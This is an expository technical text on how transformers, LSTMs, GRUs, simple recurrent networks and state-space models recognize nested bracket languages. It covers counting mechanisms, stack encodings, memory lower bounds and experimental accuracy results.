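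The paper argues that a transformer cannot handle nesting deeper than its number of layers, because each layer resolves one level. But its models with four and eight layers lost accuracy at almost the same rate, which suggests that the number of layers was not the main limit here. The argument does not apply to bracket matching, since the depth-counting generator needs only two layers for any fixed depth.

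### Models that write out their steps

A language model that writes intermediate steps before answering could write out the current stack after each bracket. The top of the stack would then always be the last item written, so the model would not have to find it by comparing depths.

Reasoning models write a lot of text to judge long strings. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) asked five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to judge whether bracket strings were properly nested. The strings had three bracket types and were 2 to 500 symbols long, with 100 strings for each length. The models could write up to 75,000 tokens per problem.

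Laber and colleagues describe the probability of a correct answer at length n with the formula

p(n) = p_∞ + (p_0 − p_∞) · exp(−n/ν)

Here p_0 is the probability for very short strings, p_∞ is the level it approaches for very long ones, and ν sets how quickly the probability falls. Larger models had a larger ν, so they could handle longer strings, but doubling the number of parameters less than doubled ν. On long strings, the probability approached 50% for the larger models, no better than guessing. It approached zero for the smaller ones because they often gave no answer.

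Length and depth increased together in this test. The string generator opened a bracket with probability 0.6 and closed one with probability 0.4 until it had placed n/2 opening brackets, where n is the string's length. The depth at that point is usually about n/6, or roughly 80 levels in a string of 500 symbols. Writing out the whole stack after every symbol of such a string would take around 20,000 symbols. The models may have failed because of the depth, the number of steps or both.

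A very small test by Schulz and colleagues separated the effects of length and depth in arithmetic. GPT-5.1 Instant, an older OpenAI model that answers quickly, solved all five long flat expressions but only two of five nested seven levels deep, even though the flat ones had more terms. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, solved all of them, taking three to four minutes for each. It may have used a calculator or run a program, so its success does not show that written steps alone were enough.

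## How do recurrent networks match brackets, and what does attention save?

A recurrent network reads a string once, from left to right, so anything it will need later has to be in its hidden state, a vector of fixed size that it updates after each symbol. With one bracket type, the state only has to hold a count of the open brackets, but with two or more it has to hold the whole stack. A transformer can instead use attention to look up the open brackets in the string when it needs them.

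### How an LSTM cell counts

An LSTM keeps a cell state c alongside its output h. At each step it computes a candidate value c̃_t between −1 and 1 for each cell, and three gates between 0 and 1. It then updates the cell and the output:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t

h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old value stays, the input gate i_t sets how much of the candidate the cell adds, and the output gate o_t sets how much of the cell's value reaches the rest of the network.

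Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) explain in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that a cell becomes a counter when its forget and input gates both stay at 1. If the candidate is +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one, the update is c_t = c_{t−1} ± 1. On the running example `( [ ] [ ( ) ]`, the cell holds the exact depth after each bracket, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1. An attention head can only average, so recovering the depth takes extra steps to undo the division by position.

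The gates have to be very close to 1. If the forget gate stayed at 0.99, a bracket that opened 100 steps ago would add only 0.37 to the count. Large weights push the gates so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1.

The output is 0 at depth 0 and 0.76 at depth 1, so the network can easily distinguish an empty stack from a non-empty one. Depths 3 and 4 give 0.995 and 0.999, which are harder to separate. An LSTM that has to recognize a maximum depth can count in smaller steps, such as 0.1.

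### Why simple recurrent networks and GRUs cannot count this way

A simple recurrent network has no gates. Its update is

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

Suppose we try to build a counter from one unit with the rule h_t = tanh(h_{t−1} ± 0.1). For `( ( ( ) ) )` it gives:

| Symbol | `(` | `(` | `(` | `)` | `)` | `)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the unit | 0.100 | 0.197 | 0.289 | 0.186 | 0.086 | −0.014 |

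The unit's value at a given depth differs depending on whether brackets are opening or closing, and it ends below zero. If brackets keep opening, the value levels off at about 0.61, so it is practically the same at depths 50 and 100. Smaller steps extend the usable range, but Weiss and colleagues argue that a network that learns steps small enough for its training strings will still fail soon beyond the range those strings cover.

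The GRU, another popular recurrent network, has gates but no separate cell. Its update is

h_t = z_t · h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) · h̃_t

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and the candidate h̃_t, with both weights set by a single gate z_t. Since h̃_t lies between −1 and 1, the state can never leave that range. To keep the old count in full, the GRU has to set z_t to 1, and then it can't add anything. An LSTM also loses its counter if its input gate always equals one minus its forget gate.

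A finite-precision recurrent network with d units of p bits each has at most 2^(dp) states, so a finite automaton can represent it, as *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, prove that simple recurrent networks of finite precision recognize exactly the regular languages. An LSTM's counter is also limited, but the limit is high, because a 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to about 16.8 million. For a bounded language, even a simple recurrent network has enough states in principle.

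### Counters in trained networks

Weiss and colleagues trained networks with ten units to recognize strings of n a's followed by n b's, which have the same structure as n opening brackets followed by n closing ones. The training strings went up to n = 100. The LSTM used particular cells to count and classified strings correctly up to n = 256. Beyond that, it began to accept strings with one extra b.

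The LSTM made mistakes because its gates were not quite at their limits. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 and falls by 0.98, so that 100 nested pairs would leave it one unit too high. The GRU had no clear counting units and made the same kind of mistake from n = 39, well within its training range. On 1,000 random test strings, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87.0%.

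These strings go up once and come down once. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, tested strings whose depth can rise and fall any number of times. They trained networks with three to eight hidden units on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. A string counted as correct only if the network predicted the permitted next symbols at every position. The table gives the median percentage correct over ten runs, on strings of 52 to 100 symbols:

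| Language | Simple network | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In an LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, where six bracket types may cross, six of the eight cells closely followed the depths of the six types. A single unit was enough for Dyck-1.

Counting is not enough for Dyck-2. The order of the open brackets determines which must close first, but counters hold the same values after `( [` as after `[ (`.

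Suzgun and colleagues also trained a four-unit LSTM to predict only the last closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string, and it often reached full accuracy. This task doesn't need a stack, because only one bracket is still open at that point, and counting the open brackets of each type is enough to identify it.

### A stack in a single number

One number can record the order of the brackets if the network does more than add and subtract 1. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, use an older encoding of this kind to build a recurrent network that can simulate any deterministic machine with a stack. Write b = 0 for a round bracket and b = 1 for a square one. The network then changes the stored number v as follows:

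- push: v becomes v/4 + b/2 + 1/4
- pop: v becomes 4v − 2b − 1

If v = 0 for an empty stack, then v is 0.8125 after the prefix `( [` and 0.4375 after `[ (`. The network reads the top of the stack by computing 4v − 2 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. This gives 1 (square) for the first prefix and 0 (round) for the second. Popping the square bracket from the first stack returns v to 0.25, the value for a single round bracket.

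Each level of the stack takes two more binary digits, so the required precision grows with depth. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number runs out of digits after roughly 15 pushes of this kind. A bound on depth therefore limits the precision the network needs, whatever the length of the string.

### A stack in separate slots

Hewitt and colleagues keep the precision of each unit fixed, and spread the stack over more units instead. Their LSTM divides its cell state into D slots, each able to hold one bracket type. The bottom of the stack is in slot 1. The gates do all the work:

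1. To push, the network offers the new bracket's type to every slot, but the input gate is open only at the first empty one. The forget gate stays at 1, so the old contents remain.
2. To pop, the forget gate closes at the top slot and erases it.
3. After either step, the output gate hides every slot below the top one, so the output shows only the bracket that may close next.

The gates find the top of the stack from the previous output, where it is the only slot that is not empty. On the running example with D = 3, the slots contain:

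| Position | Symbol | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Visible in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `(` | – | – | slot 1 |
| 2 | `[` | `(` | `[` | – | slot 2 |
| 3 | `]` | `(` | – | – | slot 1 |
| 4 | `[` | `(` | `[` | – | slot 2 |
| 5 | `(` | `(` | `[` | `(` | slot 3 |
| 6 | `)` | `(` | `[` | – | slot 2 |
| 7 | `]` | `(` | – | – | slot 1 |

At position 6, the network can read the square bracket again without searching for it. It doesn't need a separate depth count either, because another bracket may open unless slot D is full, and the string may end if every slot is empty.

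Each slot uses 3⌈log₂ k⌉ − 1 units. Some hold the bits of the type code, some hold the opposite of each bit, and the rest are constants that adjust the scores. The opposites are necessary because every 1 in a code such as 01 also appears in 11, so a score based only on the 1s could not distinguish the two types. The whole LSTM has 3D⌈log₂ k⌉ − D units.

A simple recurrent network needs twice as many hidden units. It keeps the top of the stack in the first slot, so a push shifts everything one way and a pop shifts everything the other way. Its single recurrent matrix cannot switch between the two shifts, so the network computes both results in separate halves of its state, and the current symbol sets the wrong half to zero.

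For k = 128 and D = 15, the type code has 7 bits. Each LSTM slot takes 20 units, so the LSTM needs 300 units. The simple network needs 600. A design with one unit for each possible stack would need about 4 × 10³¹.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size their formula gives, for up to 128 bracket types and depth bounds of 3 and 5. After training on 20 million tokens, the LSTMs had an error rate below 0.01% on closing brackets, even in strings up to twice the length of the longest training string. With 128 types and five levels there are more than 34 billion possible stacks, so the training data could include fewer than one in a thousand of them. The LSTMs must have learned something more general than a separate response to each stack.

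### Why no recurrent network can use less

The lower bound comes from counting stacks. There are k^D different stacks of height D, and a recurrent network needs a separate state for each, just as a finite-state machine does.

With d units of p bits, this means

2^(dp) ≥ k^D, and therefore d ≥ D log₂ k / p

The argument applies to any update rule. For k = 128 and D = 15, the state must hold at least 105 bits, which requires 105 one-bit units or four 32-bit units. Hewitt and colleagues treat p as a constant, so their construction is optimal up to a constant factor, but the bound allows far fewer units if the network can use all the bits in each one.

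### Do trained LSTMs hold the stack?

A transformer can predict the next closing bracket from a vector that holds only the top of the stack, but a recurrent network that is always right must hold the whole stack in its state. Probing such a network can therefore only help to show how it stores the stack, not whether it does.

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal trained a probe to read the depth from the cell state of an LSTM that had learned Dyck-2. The probe, which had one hidden layer of 32 units, was right at every position of every test string.

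To test for the stack's contents, they instead added ten linear classifiers to the LSTM's output, one for each of the top ten places in the stack, and trained them together with the LSTM. Each classifier predicted whether its place held a round bracket, a square bracket or nothing. This worked on strings of up to 150 symbols, although the training strings had at most 50. Because the training rewarded the LSTM for storing the stack in a form that linear classifiers could read, the result shows that an LSTM can learn such a code, but not whether it would do so without the extra reward.

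They also compared LSTMs with transformers on strings no more than ten levels deep. Both kinds of model trained on strings of 2 to 50 symbols, and a string again counted only if every prediction was right. The scores are averages over the five best settings of each model:

| Language | Model | Lengths 2–50 | Lengths 52–100 | Lengths 102–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | LSTM | 99.9% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
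| Dyck-2 | Transformer | 99.9% | 92.1% | 36.3% |
| Dyck-4 | LSTM | 99.9% | 95.1% | 87.0% |
| Dyck-4 | Transformer | 94.4% | 49.3% | 5.6% |

Without the depth bound, the LSTM's accuracy on Dyck-2 strings of 52 to 100 symbols was 75.1%, so bounding the depth removed most of its errors at that length. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal suggest that the transformers may have failed on longer strings because of their position encodings.

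These LSTMs did far better on Dyck-2 than those Suzgun and colleagues trained, so the architecture did not cause the earlier failure. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal attribute the improvement to a wider search over training settings, and report that LSTMs with only eight units could also learn the shorter strings.

In another experiment, both kinds of model trained on strings of 2 to 100 symbols with depths up to 15, and were then tested on strings in the same length range at greater depths, one level at a time. Both got gradually worse as depth increased, the transformers somewhat less so. Recurrence helps with longer strings but does not solve the problem of new depths.

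### State-space models

State-space models are recurrent networks with a simpler update, which lets a computer process all positions of a training string in parallel. Mamba is a well-known example. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, write the update of each unit as

h_t = A(x_t) · h_{t−1} + B(x_t)

The gate A and the increment B depend on the current input but not on the previous state. Counting is easy with A fixed at 1 and B set to +1 or −1. However, a single layer cannot reproduce the LSTM's use of slots, because its gates cannot depend on which slot is free.

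Sarrof and colleagues use a two-layer recurrent network to match brackets. The first layer computes the current depth. The second has one slot for each depth, and an opening bracket overwrites only the slot for its own depth. The network finds the top of the stack by reading the slot for the current depth.

This works almost like a stack, but closing a bracket erases nothing. After position 6 of the running example, slot 3 still contains the round bracket that has just closed. The network does not use it because the depth is now 2, and the next bracket to open at depth 3 will replace it. The method still needs memory of order D log k, which matches the lower bound. It also resembles the transformer that counts depth and then looks up a bracket, except that the recurrent network has to keep the slots in its state.

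In a test on Dyck-(8,10), two-layer Mamba models trained on strings of up to 700 symbols were almost perfect on strings of up to 1,400. On Dyck-1 and similar languages, where the count has no bound, Mamba was perfect at the training lengths but did worse than transformers on longer strings. Sarrof and colleagues suggest that this is because an unbounded counter reaches values that never occurred in training.

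*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that Gated DeltaNet, a related recurrent design, can track every star-free language at fixed precision, even with only non-negative eigenvalues (roughly, when it can keep or shrink stored values but not flip their sign). This result covers bounded Dyck languages, which are star-free.

Being able to count in theory does not guarantee good results in practice. *State Propagation Also Satisfies* (2026) reports results for models trained on Dyck-1 strings of length 16 and tested on length 64. Simple recurrent networks averaged 98.8% over five runs, two complex-valued state-space models averaged 84.5% and 87.1%, and one Mamba run scored 86.8%. The simple networks cannot count without limit, but a Dyck-1 string of 64 symbols is at most 32 levels deep.

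Jiang found a similar order in four-layer models trained to output depth, with a cap of ten levels. On strings up to three times the training length, recurrent networks did best, followed by state-space models and then transformers. A probe could read the depth perfectly after the transformer's first layer, while in Mamba and the recurrent networks it became readable gradually over the layers. This may be because one attention layer can count brackets over the whole prefix at once.

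### What attention saves

A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so its latest vector doesn't have to store every open bracket. In Yao and colleagues' two-layer generator, that vector needs to hold only the depth used in the search and the one bracket type it retrieves. Each layer uses memory of order log k per token, without the factor D.

For k = 128 and D = 15, the vector has about 12 numbers: eight for the type code, which must also cover the start token, and four for openness, position and depth. The table compares this with the two recurrent constructions:

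| | Simple network | LSTM | Two-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a layer | 600 | 300 | about 12 |
| Numbers to keep after 1,000 symbols, per layer | 600 | 300 | about 12,000 |
| Bits per number | fixed | fixed | order log n |
| Time for a string of length n | order n | order n | order n² |

(The LSTM also has an output for each cell, which would double its figure in the second row.)

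Attention therefore saves width but not total memory. The transformer has to keep a vector for every earlier position, so after about 25 symbols it stores more numbers per layer than the LSTM has units. It also needs higher numerical precision as strings get longer.

Attention saves much more on tasks where any part of the input may be needed later. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which a network reads N symbols and must then output the one at a given position. A one-layer transformer can do this with a width of order log N, but a recurrent network that stores numbers with p bits each needs at least N/p units, or 313 units for 10,000 symbols and 32-bit numbers. In a bracket string of bounded depth, a recurrent network can discard every pair that has closed, so its memory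 need not grow with the length of the string.

Yao and colleagues tested the difference in width on Dyck-(8,10). On strings longer than those in training, a two-layer transformer passed 95% accuracy on closing brackets at width 30, and a one-layer LSTM did so at width 50. They passed 90% at widths 20 and 40, respectively. These widths are per layer, so the transformer that passed 95% used 60 numbers per token across its two layers, compared with the LSTM's 50 hidden units and 50 cells.

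They then tried harder languages with widths of at most 50. The transformer scored above 94% on longer strings in all of them, but the LSTM fell below 80% on three. We can compare these results with the two theoretical figures for recurrent networks:

| Language | Minimum memory | Units in the LSTM construction | LSTM's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(8,10) | 30 bits | 80 | above 95% at width 50 |
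| Dyck-(128,10) | 70 bits | 200 | below 80% |
| Dyck-(32,15) | 75 bits | 210 | below 80% |
| Dyck-(128,15) | 105 bits | 300 | below 80% |

The lower bound does not explain the failures, because even the hardest language requires only about two bits in each of 50 units. On Dyck-(8,10), the trained LSTM managed with fewer units than the construction uses, so it must have stored the stack more compactly. An even more compact encoding could exist for the three hardest languages, but training did not produce one that worked well.

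Unlike a recurrent network, a one-layer transformer must grow in proportion to the string's length, N, to recognize bounded Dyck languages. To prove this, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who each see part of the string. If the transformer has width m, H heads and p-bit numbers, Alice and Bob can compute its output by exchanging only 3m(p + log N)H bits. Each adds up their own part of the attention average, and they combine the totals.

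A simple case shows why this leads to a limit. Take strings made only of short pairs, such as `( ) [ ] ( )`, and let Alice see the opening brackets and Bob the closing ones. The string is valid exactly when their two lists of types are the same. To check this with certainty, they must exchange at least N/2 bits, so

3m(p + log N)H ≥ N/2

With one head and 32-bit numbers, a one-layer transformer must have a width of at least 4 for 1,000 symbols and about 340 for 100,000. A two-layer transformer avoids this limit, as does a recurrent network, which compares each closing bracket with its partner when it reads the closing bracket and can then discard both.
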